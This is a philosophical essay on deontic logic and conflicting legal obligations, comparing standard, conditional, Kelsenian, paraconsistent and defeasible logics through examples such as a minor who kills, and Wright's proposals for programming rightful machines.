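In *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973), Mott took the puzzle's obvious lesson to be that what people ought to do depends on the best world they can reach from this one, whatever happens in a perfect world. SDL sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable, so it classes a world where the driver pays for the wall and a world where the driver speeds away as equally unacceptable, whereas a ranking of worlds can distinguish them.

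In the approach that Bengt Hansson published in 1969, a conditional duty is a single formula with two places. O(r|d), "given damage, payment is obligatory", is true if the driver pays in all the best worlds in which she damages the wall. For the example, one can rank the worlds from best to worst:

1. no damage and no payment
2. no damage, but payment
3. damage and payment
4. damage and no payment

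The best worlds overall contain no damage, so O¬d is true. The best worlds without damage contain no payment, so O(¬r|¬d) is true, and the best worlds with damage contain payment, so O(r|d) is true. All three obligations are compatible with d, and no sentence is redundant. *Handout Lecture 2*, by van der Torre, Parent and Sun, treats Chisholm's original example this way using system G, Lennart Åqvist's set of axioms for conditional obligation. Finer rankings can express further layers, such as a surcharge for paying late. G is also decidable, meaning a program can always determine in finitely many steps whether a formula is a theorem.

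A court that wants to order the driver to pay cannot derive her unconditional duty to pay, Or, from O(r|d) and d. Whether Or holds depends on the best worlds overall, in which she damages nothing and pays nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* asks what the point of such conditionals is if nobody can ever detach a duty from them.

The usual answer allows the inference only when d is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This suits compensation, because the wall is already broken by the time the parties reach court. The restriction also blocks repellent conclusions. If a man is going to kill his mother, and anyone who kills ought to do so gently, unrestricted inference would give him a duty to kill her gently. The restricted version gives him no such duty, because he can still refrain from killing her. Similarly, a factory that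 plans to dump waste and pay the penalty is still simply obliged not to dump it.

What counts as settled is less clear when a breach continues. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot describe a housing estate with a rule against dogs, a rule against warning signs where there are no dogs, and a rule requiring a sign where there is a dog. A resident has a dog there now, which nobody can change, but she could take it elsewhere within the hour. Visitors need the sign in the meantime.

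Conditional obligation improves on SDL in the case of the minor. One can write the statutes as O(p|k) and O(¬p|m), and these are consistent even with k and m, because a duty that holds given a killing need not hold given a killing by a minor. But G has its own version of D, which rules out conflicting duties under any single possible condition. Killings by minors are possible, so O(p|k ∧ m) and O(¬p|k ∧ m) cannot both be true, and G therefore cannot express the conflict between the statutes over this accused.

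G may even settle the case, but for a bad reason. It includes rational monotony, which extends a conditional duty to a narrower condition if that condition is permissible given the wider one. Suppose the law does not require that killers be adults, so that P(m|k) holds. Then O(p|k) extends to O(p|k ∧ m), and the court must punish the minor. The statute on minors does not extend to this case, because minors are not permitted to kill. To spare the minor punishment while keeping O(p|k), one would have to rank the worlds so that, given a killing, the killer ought to be an adult. Either outcome depends on a ranking that no legislature enacted, so neither has the justification from authoritative sources that Wright requires.

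A ranking also does not distinguish an exception from a breach. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) illustrates this with a ban on fences. If dog owners must have a fence, that duty overrides the ban, and an owner who builds one has done nothing wrong. If anyone who puts up a forbidden fence must make it white, a person who puts up a white one has still broken the ban. Yet both rules have the same form as conditional obligations, O(q|p). A court that spares the minor needs to know whether it is applying an exception or committing a breach. If the homicide statute has an exception for minors, the court has obeyed the law. If it has none, the court has breached a duty and may have something to put right.

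### Obligation and violation

Another approach drops the ideal worlds and starts from violations. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that a legal norm connects unwanted behaviour with a sanction, roughly as a cause is connected with its effect. Drawing on this idea, *A kelsenian deontic logic* (Sartor, Ciabattoni and Parent, 2021) defines something as obligatory if and only if its negation causes a violation.

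Alan Ross Anderson had tried something similar in the 1950s. He read Op as "necessarily, if not p, then the sanction follows". His version uses one sanction for every breach and yields SDL or a stronger logic. The Kelsenian logic gives each norm its own violation and replaces necessity with a causal kind of connection, written ⇒. The sequel, Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor's *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective* (2023), refers to official disapproval, which commits the authority to punish.

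The rules about the wall become d ⇒ v₁ and d ∧ ¬r ⇒ v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are separate violations. The first norm creates a duty not to damage the wall. The second creates a duty to pay in the context where damage has occurred, because a driver who then fails to pay has committed two violations instead of one. In that context the damage has already triggered v₁, so the duty to avoid damage does not reappear, and the odd duty to avoid the damage and pay for it does not arise.

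For the minor, the norms are k ∧ ¬p ⇒ v₁ and m ∧ p ⇒ v₂. The court commits the first violation if it spares her and the second if it punishes her, so when a minor has killed, the court has both a duty to punish her and a duty not to. Ciabattoni and colleagues call this relative incoherence, which means that people can comply with both duties in general but not in some particular context. Their example is a dog sitter who has agreed to bring a dog to a park that bans dogs.

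This improves on SDL and G because it lets a lawyer state the conflict accurately without contradicting herself. It is also consistent with Alchourrón and Bulygin's point that norms are neither true nor false, since the logic treats norms as connections between states of affairs and gives them no truth values. However, it does not determine what the court should do. The 2023 paper leaves resolving conflicts to future work with non-monotonic logics, and a list of unavoidable violations does not show which of them officials may rightfully act on.

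### Duties that nobody can perform

Kant's argument against conflicting duties relied on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, usually shortened to "ought implies can". *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) separates several versions of it. The weakest, expressed by axiom D, requires only logical possibility. A second, Op → ◇p, requires that p can actually come about. A third, stronger still, requires that the agent has an available choice that ensures p. A car on a patchily icy road might stop at the line even though no way of braking guarantees it. The second version allows the car to have a duty to stop there, but the third does not.

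SDL has no symbol for what can actually happen. Stig Kanger added one, defined Op as "necessarily, if all the law's demands are met, then p", and adopted the axiom that it is possible to meet them all. If Op holds, p is true in every possible world where all the demands are met. By the axiom, there is at least one such world, so p is possible, which proves Op → ◇p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Puzzle Surrounding Kant's Law* tests the result on a debtor who must repay ten dollars tonight but has just gambled away the last of his money. He still owes the ten dollars, and he can't pay it. In Kanger's logic these two statements contradict each other. To avoid the contradiction, one would have to say that the debtor cancelled his debt by gambling, which no creditor would accept.

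Richmond Thomason's solution distinguishes two questions. Someone deliberating asks what to do now, considering only the options still open. Someone judging compares how things stand with the options that were once open. By that standard the debtor ought to be paying, because he could have saved the money. Courts ask the second question when deciding whether a person is in breach and the first when deciding what to order.

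The distinction matters for any machine that can affect its own abilities. Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a stop sign and must begin braking at least 40 metres away to stop in time. If it is still at full speed at 20 metres, it can no longer comply. A program that deletes every duty the car cannot fulfil would delete the duty to stop and record no violation. The car could escape any duty this way by first making it impossible to fulfil.

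The remedy is to apply the principle while the car still has a choice. In Kanger's logic, inheritance also covers necessary means, so if stopping requires braking by the 40-metre mark, the duty to stop implies a duty to brake by then. The car breaches that duty when it passes the mark at full speed, and its later inability to stop does not undo the breach. From then on, its program has to work out what it can still do, such as slowing down and sounding the horn, and its records should show a violation. If the brakes instead failed without warning at 60 metres, the car had no earlier chance to comply and, by the same test, it would have breached no duty, though whoever maintained the brakes might have.

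## Logics that allow obligations to conflict

Deleting axiom D from SDL makes Op ∧ O¬p consistent, so a court could report that it must punish the young killer and must not punish her. But in the remaining logic, a single conflict makes everything obligatory, which logicians call deontic explosion.

### Deontic explosion

Two principles of SDL survive the deletion of D. Inheritance takes one from Op to Oq whenever p logically implies q. Aggregation combines Op and Oq into O(p ∧ q). It follows from axiom K and necessitation: p → (q → (p ∧ q)) is a tautology, necessitation puts an O in front of it, and two uses of K give Op → (Oq → O(p ∧ q)). The explosion needs only these two principles and the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction:

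1. Op, from the homicide statute
2. O¬p, from the statute on minors
3. O(p ∧ ¬p), from 1 and 2 by aggregation
4. (p ∧ ¬p) → q, by the classical rule
5. O(p ∧ ¬p) → Oq, from 4 by inheritance
6. Oq, from 3 and 5 by modus ponens

The letter q can be any statement. If it is "the court fines its own clerk", it follows that the court must fine the clerk, and the same derivation with ¬q shows that it must not. Since Pq means ¬O¬q, nothing is permitted either. The logic does not prove that the court actually fines the clerk, so the damage is limited to obligations, but a rightful machine would consult those obligations.

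In *A logic for deontic dilemmas* (2005), the philosopher Lou Goble examined ways of blocking the derivation. He returned to them in a survey chapter, *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (2013), where he asks whether each logic treats conflicts as consistent, avoids explosion, and still accounts for arguments that look plainly valid. Most logics that meet the first requirement fail one of the other two.

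### Restricting aggregation

Giving up aggregation altogether stops the derivation at line 3. The court then has a duty to punish and a duty not to punish, but no duty to do both. This also seems the right way to describe a guest who has promised to attend two weddings held at the same time.

The philosopher John Horty has used the following argument to show a drawback of logics without aggregation. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, O(f ∨ a), perhaps because of a conscription law. He ought not to fight, O¬f, perhaps because of his religion. Therefore he ought to perform alternative service, Oa. To reach this conclusion, one has to combine the premises into O((f ∨ a) ∧ ¬f), whose content implies a, and then apply inheritance. Without aggregation, one can't combine the premises and so can't derive the conclusion, even though Smith can easily fulfil both duties.

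A natural compromise is to combine duties only when it is possible to fulfil them together. Smith's argument then goes through and lines 1 and 2 above no longer yield line 3. But explosion returns by another route as long as inheritance is unrestricted. Let q be anything compatible with ¬p:

1. Op and O¬p, the conflict
2. O(p ∨ q), from Op by inheritance
3. O((p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p), from 2 and O¬p by the restricted aggregation, since ¬p and q can be true together
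4. Oq, from 3 by inheritance

A court can fine its clerk without punishing the accused, so it must fine the clerk. Steps 3 and 4 have the same form as Smith's argument. But a conscription law imposed Smith's disjunctive duty, whereas the court's is a weakened form of its duty to punish, which itself conflicts with another duty.

Goble proves a stronger result, in which q need not be compatible with ¬p. By inheritance, O¬p also implies O(¬p ∨ q). The conjunction of p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ q is equivalent to q, so the two can be true together whenever q is possible. One conflict therefore makes every possible act obligatory.

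Another version combines duties only when it is permissible to fulfil them together. Goble notes that, by the same derivation, one conflict then makes every permitted act obligatory. No act can then be optional. Suppose the judge may wear a robe and may also go without one. Given a conflict, the permission to wear the robe implies a duty to wear it, which contradicts the permission to go without.

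*A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* lists the two restrictions on aggregation and reports that each resulting logic avoids explosion. According to Goble's results, these logics avoid explosion only if inheritance is also restricted.

A logic can also restrict the order of the steps. The second route to explosion first weakens a duty by inheritance and then aggregates the result. In the "two-phase" logic of Leon van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan, one must combine compatible duties before drawing out what they imply. This permits Smith's argument but blocks the derivation of the clerk's fine. Goble objects that the logic needs two "oughts", one for premises and one for conclusions, although nothing in ordinary speech suggests that the word is ambiguous. He also doubts that what follows from a set of premises should depend on the order in which someone reasons.

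These objections seem weaker in law. Goble himself shows that the two-phase logic matches one that separates directly commanded duties from those that only follow from commands, and a statute book already records which duties the legislature enacted. However, a derived duty cannot serve as a premise in later combinations, so a court that wanted to reason further from its own ruling would have to enter the ruling as a new enactment.

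### Restricting inheritance

The remaining repair from Goble's 2005 article restricts inheritance so that, when p logically implies q, Op implies Oq only if p is permitted. In a conflict p is not permitted, because O¬p is equivalent to ¬Pp, so the court cannot move from Op to O(p ∨ q). The original derivation also fails, even with full aggregation, because line 5 would require p ∧ ¬p to be permitted. Necessitation, which has the odd result that logical truths are obligatory, rules this out. With full aggregation, though, the court still has the impossible duty O(p ∧ ¬p), so anyone who thinks that "ought" implies "can" has to restrict aggregation as well.

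Smith's argument now needs an extra premise, that he is permitted to decline to fight and perform alternative service instead. This is reasonable to assume, but it has to be added explicitly.

A more serious problem concerns duties that are combined with a conflicting one. Goble imagines a man called Roberts who ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, and who also ought to refuse to pay federal taxes and volunteer to help the homeless. The conflict is only about taxes, so one would expect Roberts to have a duty to register and a duty to volunteer. The logic cannot derive both, because whenever two duties exclude each other, it classes the content of at least one as not permitted, and no further duties can be derived from that one.

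Statutes often bundle duties in this way. Suppose the homicide statute told the court to punish the killer and notify the victim's family, and the other statute told it to spare the minor and refer her to welfare services. The court could not derive both the duty to notify and the duty to refer. Goble admits in a footnote to the 2013 chapter that he was once more optimistic about these logics, and he finds little to recommend the restriction except that it blocks explosion.

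Goble's chapter offers another candidate, which he calls basic deontic logic. Its starting point is that each proof of explosion introduces a letter, q, that is not in the premises. The logic keeps aggregation and the pattern of Smith's argument, and it lets one infer Op from O(p ∧ q). But one may replace the content of a duty only with a basic equivalent, such as "q and p" for "p and q", and never with an equivalent that adds new material. Derived duties therefore cannot mention anything that the original duties did not. Of the 13 systems that Goble compares in this part of the chapter, only the two versions of basic deontic logic pass all his tests. He still considers it somewhat ad hoc, and it has no semantics, so nobody has yet explained what "ought" means in it.

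### Paraconsistent deontic logic

Paraconsistent logics keep aggregation and inheritance but reject the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. The philosopher Graham Priest's logic LP lets a sentence be true only, false only, or both. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are. Let p be "the court punishes her" and q be "the court fines its clerk". Suppose p is both true and false in every acceptable world, and q is false and not true in some of them. Then Op and O¬p are at least true but Oq is not, so the conflict does not make everything obligatory.

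Paraconsistent logicians have to reject disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "p or q" and "not p" to q. Since p implies "p or q", the inference would let them derive any q from p and "not p". Without it, Smith's argument that he ought to perform alternative service fails. If "Smith fights" is both true and false in every acceptable world, and "Smith performs alternative service" is false and not true in at least one, then O(f ∨ a) and O¬f are true but Oa is not. This obvious conclusion fails because the logic allows for a conflict about fighting, even though Smith has no such conflict.

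Losing disjunctive syllogism also affects the application of statutes. The ordinary conditional k → Op means "not k, or Op", so deriving Op from it and the fact k is a disjunctive syllogism. A court that uses a paraconsistent logic therefore needs a stronger conditional to apply the homicide statute. Relevant logics, a family of paraconsistent logics that require a connection between premises and conclusion, provide one.

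Paraconsistent logicians could reply that Smith's argument has a tacit premise, roughly that "Smith fights" ought not to be both true and false. Goble answers that a language able to express this premise can also express a stronger negation, ∼p, meaning that p is purely false. A conflict between Op and O∼p then makes everything obligatory again. The court seems to face this kind of conflict, since a legislature that forbids punishing minors presumably wants "the court punishes her" to be purely false, not both true and false.

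### What the court can conclude

Given a conditional strong enough to apply the statutes, all of these logics can derive both Op and O¬p for the minor who has killed, but they differ on what else follows. In the table, we also assume that punishment necessarily consists in incarceration (p → c). The clerk's fine stands for any possible act unrelated to the case.

| Logic | Must the court incarcerate her (Oc)? | Must the court fine its clerk? |
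|---|---|---|
| SDL without D | Yes | Yes |
| No aggregation | Yes | No |
| Aggregation of what is jointly possible | Yes | Yes |
| Aggregation of what is jointly permitted | Yes | Yes, if it may |
| Aggregation first, inheritance afterwards | Yes | No |
| Inheritance only from permitted acts | Does not follow | No |
| Basic deontic logic | Only if the law itself requires that any punishment be incarceration | No |
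| Paraconsistent logic | Yes, if p → c is a strong conditional | No |

If Oc follows, the court must incarcerate a minor whom it must not punish, even though punishment is the only ground for locking her up in this example. *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* therefore approves of the logic that restricts inheritance for blocking Oc. But that logic also blocks the consequences of the duty not to punish her. A 20-year sentence is a punishment, so a court that must not punish should have a duty not to impose one. This duty does not follow either, because Op makes sparing her impermissible.

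### Quarantine or resolution

Wright thinks all these repairs miss the reason for admitting conflicts. In her 2022 chapter, she writes that weakening SDL's principles appears to "quarantine rather than resolve" contradictions, since the resulting logics contain no mechanism for resolving them. Paraconsistent logics seem worse to her in this respect because their purpose is to tolerate contradictions. A court that consults any of these logics learns both that it must punish and that it must not, and no rule of the logic requires it to add an exception to one statute or rank one above the other.

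The objection depends on Wright's view that nobody may enforce either duty until an authority resolves the conflict. A logic of enforceable law that leaves both Op and O¬p among its final conclusions would treat both duties as enforceable. *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* argues that when duties conflict, the logic should instead generate the consistent alternatives, work out what follows from each, and require a decision.

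Wright describes these logics correctly, but Goble intended them to describe conflicts in the law, not to resolve them. *A logic for deontic dilemmas* defines a dilemma as a situation in which both obligations are accepted without reservation and without any priority or convention to resolve them. The 2013 chapter explicitly leaves aside how to decide what to do in an irresolvable conflict and how to amend the laws that produced it. Leaving conflicts unresolved is therefore not a defect in these logics, and a court would want an accurate description of a conflict before deciding it.

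Wright's own distinction between enacted and enforceable law supports this reply, because her argument from arbitrary force does not require the logic describing enacted law to resolve conflicts as well. A machine could use a conflict-tolerant logic to work out what the statutes require, refer any conflict to a court or legislature, and act only on the answer.

There is also a reason to keep both norms on record after a case is decided. Hansson (2013), in *The Varieties of Permission*, imagines a legal code that lets employers hire and fire as they please. Parliament then adds a right not to suffer discrimination based on gender or ethnic origin, but leaves the older rule in place. Courts deal with conflicts as they arise, and either norm may prevail, depending on the circumstances. The norm that loses in one case stays in the code and can apply in the next, so a description of the law that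 left it out would be wrong.

The division of labour works only if the descriptive logic alerts somebody to conflicts. In *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, Robaldo and Pozzato (2024) find that most existing systems do not. They point out that almost all the logics in Goble's survey do not distinguish a conflict from any other consistent formula. The exceptions are adaptive logics, which store conflicts separately as abnormalities.

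Robaldo and Pozzato therefore built a system on RDF, a standard format for data on the web, that represents conflicts explicitly. They envisage software that would notify legislators of conflicts and suggest ways to remove them. Searching for pairs of the form Op and O¬p would not be enough, because some conflicts depend on facts about the world. In one of their examples, drivers who park in Sketty must pay £3 at a meter, and the government then prohibits cash payments. The two rules conflict only because the meter takes nothing but cash. Robaldo and Pozzato conclude that a driver who has to break one of the rules should not be sanctioned for it, which agrees with Wright's principle about enforcement.

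Wright's complaint that these logics shut down inference remains partly justified. Whoever resolves the minor's case needs to know that punishing her means incarcerating her, but the logic that restricts inheritance blocks this inference when it is needed. The resolving procedure can recover it by setting aside one statute at a time and applying the logic to the rest. Without the homicide statute, only the duty not to punish remains. If the statute on minors is set aside instead, the duty to punish remains, and Oc follows once the court adds that punishment is permitted (Pp). The court has to add Pp expressly because it does not follow from the absence of a prohibition.

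The procedure also has to prevent anyone from acting on either duty until the conflict is resolved, because the logic does not. For example, a self-driving car's legal module might pass both "stop" and "do not stop" to the software that plans its route. If the planner follows whichever instruction it processes first, the car will have resolved the conflict by an accident of programming, without any authority to do so.

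## Defeasible rules and the choice between consistent outcomes

Ordinary logic is monotonic, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Lawyers don't reason this way. A lawyer who hears only that someone has killed will say that the court must punish the killer, but will take it back on learning that the killer is twelve. Non-monotonic logics allow such withdrawals by treating some rules as defeasible, meaning that they apply unless something else in the case defeats them. These logics appeal to Wright because they can produce consistent rulings from conflicting statutes.

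### Keeping as many rules as possible

*A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* defines a simple version. Let F be the facts, which nobody may give up, and K the defeasible rules. A subset of K is maximally consistent with F if it is consistent with F and adding any other rule from K would create a contradiction. A sentence follows from F and K if, for every such subset, it follows by ordinary logic from F and that subset.

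Suppose K contains the rules that birds fly and that penguins do not. If F contains only the fact that Chilly is a bird, both rules can be kept, and it follows that Chilly flies. If F also contains the fact that Chilly is a penguin, only one of the rules can be kept. Chilly flies if we keep the first rule and doesn't fly if we keep the second, so the earlier conclusion no longer follows from every maximal subset, and neither does its negation.

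For the minor who kills, F contains k and m, and K contains the two statutes, k → Op and m → O¬p. These formulas are consistent, because Op and O¬p contradict each other only if duties cannot conflict. The fixed part must therefore also include that principle, which is axiom D of standard deontic logic. Wright also adds D in her sample program for a shooting in self-defence. D describes enacted law poorly, but it is used here only to check each proposed outcome.

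| Statutes kept | Consistent with the fixed part? | Maximal? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | No | None |
| Homicide statute | Yes | Yes | Op |
| Statute on minors | Yes | Yes | O¬p |
| Both | No | – | – |

The two maximal subsets give two extensions, which are consistent sets of conclusions supported by the facts and rules. Both contain k and m, but the first also contains Op, the duty to punish, and the second contains O¬p, the duty not to punish. If punishment necessarily means incarceration, the duty to incarcerate, Oc, belongs only to the first extension.

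This simple definition lets a court infer a person's age from her crime, which no court should do. Suppose the court knows that the accused has killed but doesn't know her age. Both statutes can stay, so Op follows. By D there is then no duty to spare her. The other statute would create that duty if she were a minor, so she must be an adult. A birth certificate could defeat this conclusion, but the court should not have reached it in the first place. Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980 avoids the problem by treating each defeasible rule as a one-way inference. Given k, the court may accept Op unless something already accepted contradicts it, but it can't use a rule to infer from the absence of a duty that the condition for that duty is false. When both facts are known, default logic yields the same two extensions.

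### A duty to spare her, or no duty to punish her

When Wright lists the extensions in the 2023 paper, she uses the weaker form of the statute on minors, m → ¬Op. This makes D unnecessary, but it also changes the law. A judge could send the girl to prison for 20 years or send her home without breaching the statute. Under the stronger form, O¬p, sending her to prison breaks the law and gives her lawyer a ground of appeal.

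Wright says that justice requires punishment to be either obligatory or not obligatory. An outcome containing ¬Op meets that condition but leaves open whether the girl will go to prison. To settle her position, a ruling has to specify whether the court must punish her, must not punish her, or may do either. The last can be a good ruling if the law gives the court discretion, but a statute that forbids punishing minors gives it none.

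### Sceptical and credulous reasoning

The logic has produced two extensions, but the court still needs to know what follows from the premises. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, discusses the standard options using a well-known example. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not.

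A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension. Such a reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, and concludes only that the accused is a minor who has killed and that the court has one duty or the other. Wright's definition of consequence is sceptical, because it requires a conclusion to follow from every maximal subset, but she argues for credulous reasoning.

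The word "credulous" is used for two policies that lead to very different results. One is to accept whatever holds in at least one extension. The court then accepts both Op, from the first extension, and O¬p, from the second, so the conflict returns. This does not cause explosion, because no extension contains the conjunction Op ∧ O¬p, but the court can no longer use the accepted sentences as premises for ordinary reasoning. Horty calls the result peculiar for this reason.

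This policy does have some merit as an account of enacted law, though. *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes two deontic logics that he builds from the same defaults. In the first, something ought to be done if at least one extension supports it, so duties can conflict. The second prevents such conflicts by requiring every extension to support it. A lawyer describing the statute book could use the first logic to report that the law both requires and forbids punishing the girl, but an official about to use force could not rely on that logic.

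The other credulous policy is to pick one extension and accept everything in it. Wright needs this policy and defines credulous reasoning accordingly. Horty thinks it is sensible, or at least common, but doubts that anyone could formalize it as a consequence relation. If the choice is arbitrary, two people with the same premises may choose different extensions, and so may one person on different days.

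Picking an extension at random does little harm when the subject is Nixon's opinions. But if two courts sentencing two young killers each do this, one killer may go to prison and the other go home under the same law. Wright objects to conflicting duties because enforcing them makes force arbitrary, and a random choice between extensions would be arbitrary too. Someone with the authority to choose between them must do so. Wright intends that choice to stay in the machine's store of rules and conclusions and to constrain later reasoning.

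### Why a court has to decide

The argument against scepticism is that courts have to decide cases. A historian can suspend judgment about Nixon indefinitely, but the state must either jail the accused or not, even while the logic leaves the question open. On Kant's account, public law exists to settle disputes about rights that private judgment cannot settle. Wright concludes that without an authoritative ruling, enforcement and failure to enforce are both wrongfully coercive.

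In her thesis, Wright considers whether courts could refuse to hear such cases. Her example is the driver of a runaway trolley who must either stay on course and kill five people or turn and kill one, despite a strict legal duty not to kill any of them. She argues that courts that decline to rule in effect enforce a new rule under which either choice is legal. Such a rule might be just if a legislature, court or executive agency adopted it openly. Without an openly adopted rule, the driver has no right to decide who dies, and the people in danger may resist.

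Wright has not been consistent on this last point. In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, she writes that when no law or precedent controls, a person may, strictly legally, resolve the conflict however she wishes. The view in the thesis is better. Nobody may rightfully punish the driver for either choice while the conflict is open, but that does not give her a right to choose, especially on an account that denies private people the authority to settle one another's rights.

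A sceptic could answer that criminal law already has a way of handling doubt. Under the rule of lenity, American courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour when they cannot otherwise resolve the ambiguity. A sceptical logic combined with such a rule would definitely answer that the court does not punish the girl. Wright can accept this answer because it comes from a legal rule. But this approach works only because one side of a criminal case has a presumption in its favour. If two neighbours claim the same strip of land and neither has such a presumption, a court that declines to decide leaves the land with whichever of them has already fenced it.

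Some duties may hold however the court rules. Suppose the law requires a court to notify the welfare agency whenever it punishes a minor, and also whenever it spares a killer. The duty to notify then holds in both extensions, but for incompatible reasons, which makes it what logicians call a floating conclusion. Horty warns against accepting such conclusions automatically. He imagines a man whose parents are both dying, each with half a million dollars to leave. The man's brother writes that he will inherit from their mother but not their father, and his sister writes the reverse. On either account he gets half a million dollars, so he considers putting down a large deposit on a yacht. But the letters contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, and both may be, which could leave him with nothing.

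The conclusion that the court must notify the agency seems safer than the conclusion about the yacht. If the court must either punish or spare the girl, one of the two reasons for notifying the agency will apply whichever it chooses, so it can notify the agency today. The conclusion becomes risky again if the court has another option, such as transferring the case, under which neither reason would apply.

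### Ranking the rules inside the logic

Many logicians would say that a program can choose between the two extensions in the way lawyers already choose between conflicting rules. Lawyers prefer a more specific law to a more general one, a later law to an earlier one, and a higher law, such as a constitution, to a lower one. A logic can include a priority ordering on its defeasible rules and keep only the extensions that respect it. Rintanen, in *Lexicographic priorities in default logic*, compares extensions somewhat as a dictionary orders words, by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. If the statute on minors ranks above the homicide statute, the logic keeps only the extension containing O¬p, and the court must not punish the girl.

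Some systems build in a particular priority. In the logic of *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), a more specific obligation automatically overrides a conflicting, more general one. If neither overrides the other, the logic counts the pair as inconsistent, and every sentence about obligations follows. This seems to happen in the case of the minor who kills, because neither statute is a special case of the other, so the court would again face a form of deontic explosion.

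Defeasible deontic logic, which the computer scientist Guido Governatori and others have developed over many years, handles unranked rules more gently. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, describe a legal system by a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation that records which rules are stronger than which. Leaving aside rules that grant permissions, one proves a duty to do an act in two steps:

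1. Find a rule that requires the act and whose conditions the facts satisfy.
2. For every rule against the act whose conditions are also satisfied, find a stronger applicable rule in favour of it.

If the statute on minors is superior, the duty to spare the girl passes both steps. The duty to punish her fails at the second step, because no rule overrides the statute on minors. As long as the superiority relation contains no cycles and the facts list no conflicting duties, nobody can prove an act both obligatory and forbidden. Proving both would require a stronger rule on the other side to override each applicable rule, and with finitely many rules the superiority relation would then contain a cycle.

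This method is also fast. The number of extensions doubles with each unrelated conflict that has two possible outcomes, so twenty such conflicts give more than a million. Governatori and colleagues compute all the duties without listing the extensions, and show that the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori 2024) later implemented the system in answer set programming.

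When nobody has ranked the rules, the logic is sceptical. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule keeps vehicles out of a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Without a ranking, an ambulance driver has no provable duty to enter or to stay out. Both acts are then "weakly permitted", meaning only that the rules establish no prohibition. Similarly, the court has no provable duty to punish the girl or to spare her, and both are weakly permitted.

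This is harmless as long as readers remember how little weak permission means, but *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023), which connects a logic of this type with possible worlds, treats the failure to prove an obligation as permission to do the opposite. A court that read the result this way would think it could either imprison the girl or release her, although one statute requires punishment, the other forbids it, and no one has given the court discretion. Wright's thesis warns about this hidden rule in its discussion of courts that refuse to rule.

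### Who may set the priorities

Wright objects to built-in priorities because she thinks courts and legislatures, not programmers and logicians, should decide which law prevails. She accepts preferring the more specific rule when reasoning about facts. Chilly the penguin counts as a bird only because penguins are birds, so it makes sense to follow the rule about penguins. But she denies that the same inference is always right in law.

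Her example in the thesis has three premises: killers should be punished, all soldiers are killers, and soldiers should not be punished. Soldiers are then a special class of killers, so a program that applies specificity automatically will exempt a soldier called Buzz from punishment. But Buzz's killings may have been war crimes. A court would want to know whether the exemption for soldiers was meant to cover war crimes, and it can't learn that from the premise that all soldiers are killers.

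Adding a statute that punishes soldiers who commit war crimes would let specificity give the right result, because that statute is more specific still. This works for crimes that a legislature has already thought to except, but not for the first case of a new kind. It also fails if the law on war crimes covers civilians as well as soldiers, since neither statute is then a special case of the other.

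The maxims can also conflict with each other. If a general criminal code of 2020 conflicts with a 1990 statute on soldiers, the code is the later law but the statute is the more specific one. Lawyers have a further maxim for this case, under which the older special law survives the newer general one, but legislatures can override that too. Doyle and Wellman found the same difficulty in default reasoning generally, where the criteria that researchers had proposed for preferring one default to another conflict more often than anyone had realised. They analysed the problem with results from social choice theory, which studies how to combine several rankings into one.

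The best reply to Wright is that legal systems enact priority rules themselves. The United States Constitution makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law, so a programmer who encodes this ranking does not choose it herself. A ranking can also come from the wording of a single section. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act forbids anyone without a licence from engaging in credit activity. Governatori and colleagues encode this as a general prohibition and a permission for licence holders, and rank the permission higher to reproduce the exception that parliament wrote.

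Wright mentions that American law has complex priority rules and a large body of law about how to interpret them. She takes this as a reason to leave the rules to the authorities, but it is equally a reason to include them in the machine's legal knowledge, like any other law. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty allows priorities to vary, so that a ranking can itself be the conclusion of a defeasible rule. A program could then store "federal law prevails" with its source and any exceptions, and withdraw the ranking if a court held that the two laws did not really conflict.

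So the objection rules out only priorities that nobody enacted, such as a specificity rule that came with the software. Enacted priorities would settle many routine conflicts, and a machine that referred every one of those to a judge would be useless. But they do not settle the case of the minor, in which no maxim applies and the example supplies no ranking. If a programmer ranks the statute on minors higher because imprisoning children seems cruel to her, she may be right about the cruelty, but she has made a decision that belongs to a legislature or court.

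### What is left for the logic to do

In the case of the minor, the logic contributes little by listing two outcomes for a judge to choose between, since any lawyer could write down both in a minute. The listing becomes more useful when conflicts interact. For example, two more rules might apply to the case: the court must publish the name of anyone it has a duty to punish, and it must not publish the name of a minor.

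There now seem to be two questions, whether to punish the girl and whether to name her, and four possible pairs of answers. But only three extensions exist:

- The court spares her and withholds her name.
- The court punishes her and withholds her name.
- The court punishes her and publishes her name.

No extension requires the court both to spare her and to publish her name, because the only reason for publishing it is the duty to punish. If the judge decides to spare her, the second conflict, over publicity, never arises. A judge who considered publicity first could waste time on a question that a decision to spare her would make irrelevant. With 15 interacting rules, few people could find all the consistent outcomes by hand. A program can find them and show what each would lead to, including incarceration.

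Each outcome also shows which rules the judge would have to set aside to reach it. This provides some of the precision Wright demands, though setting aside the homicide statute is cruder than making an exception for minors. The logic does not supply a justification, however, because each ruling on punishment has the support of one statute and nothing in the construction makes either ruling better.

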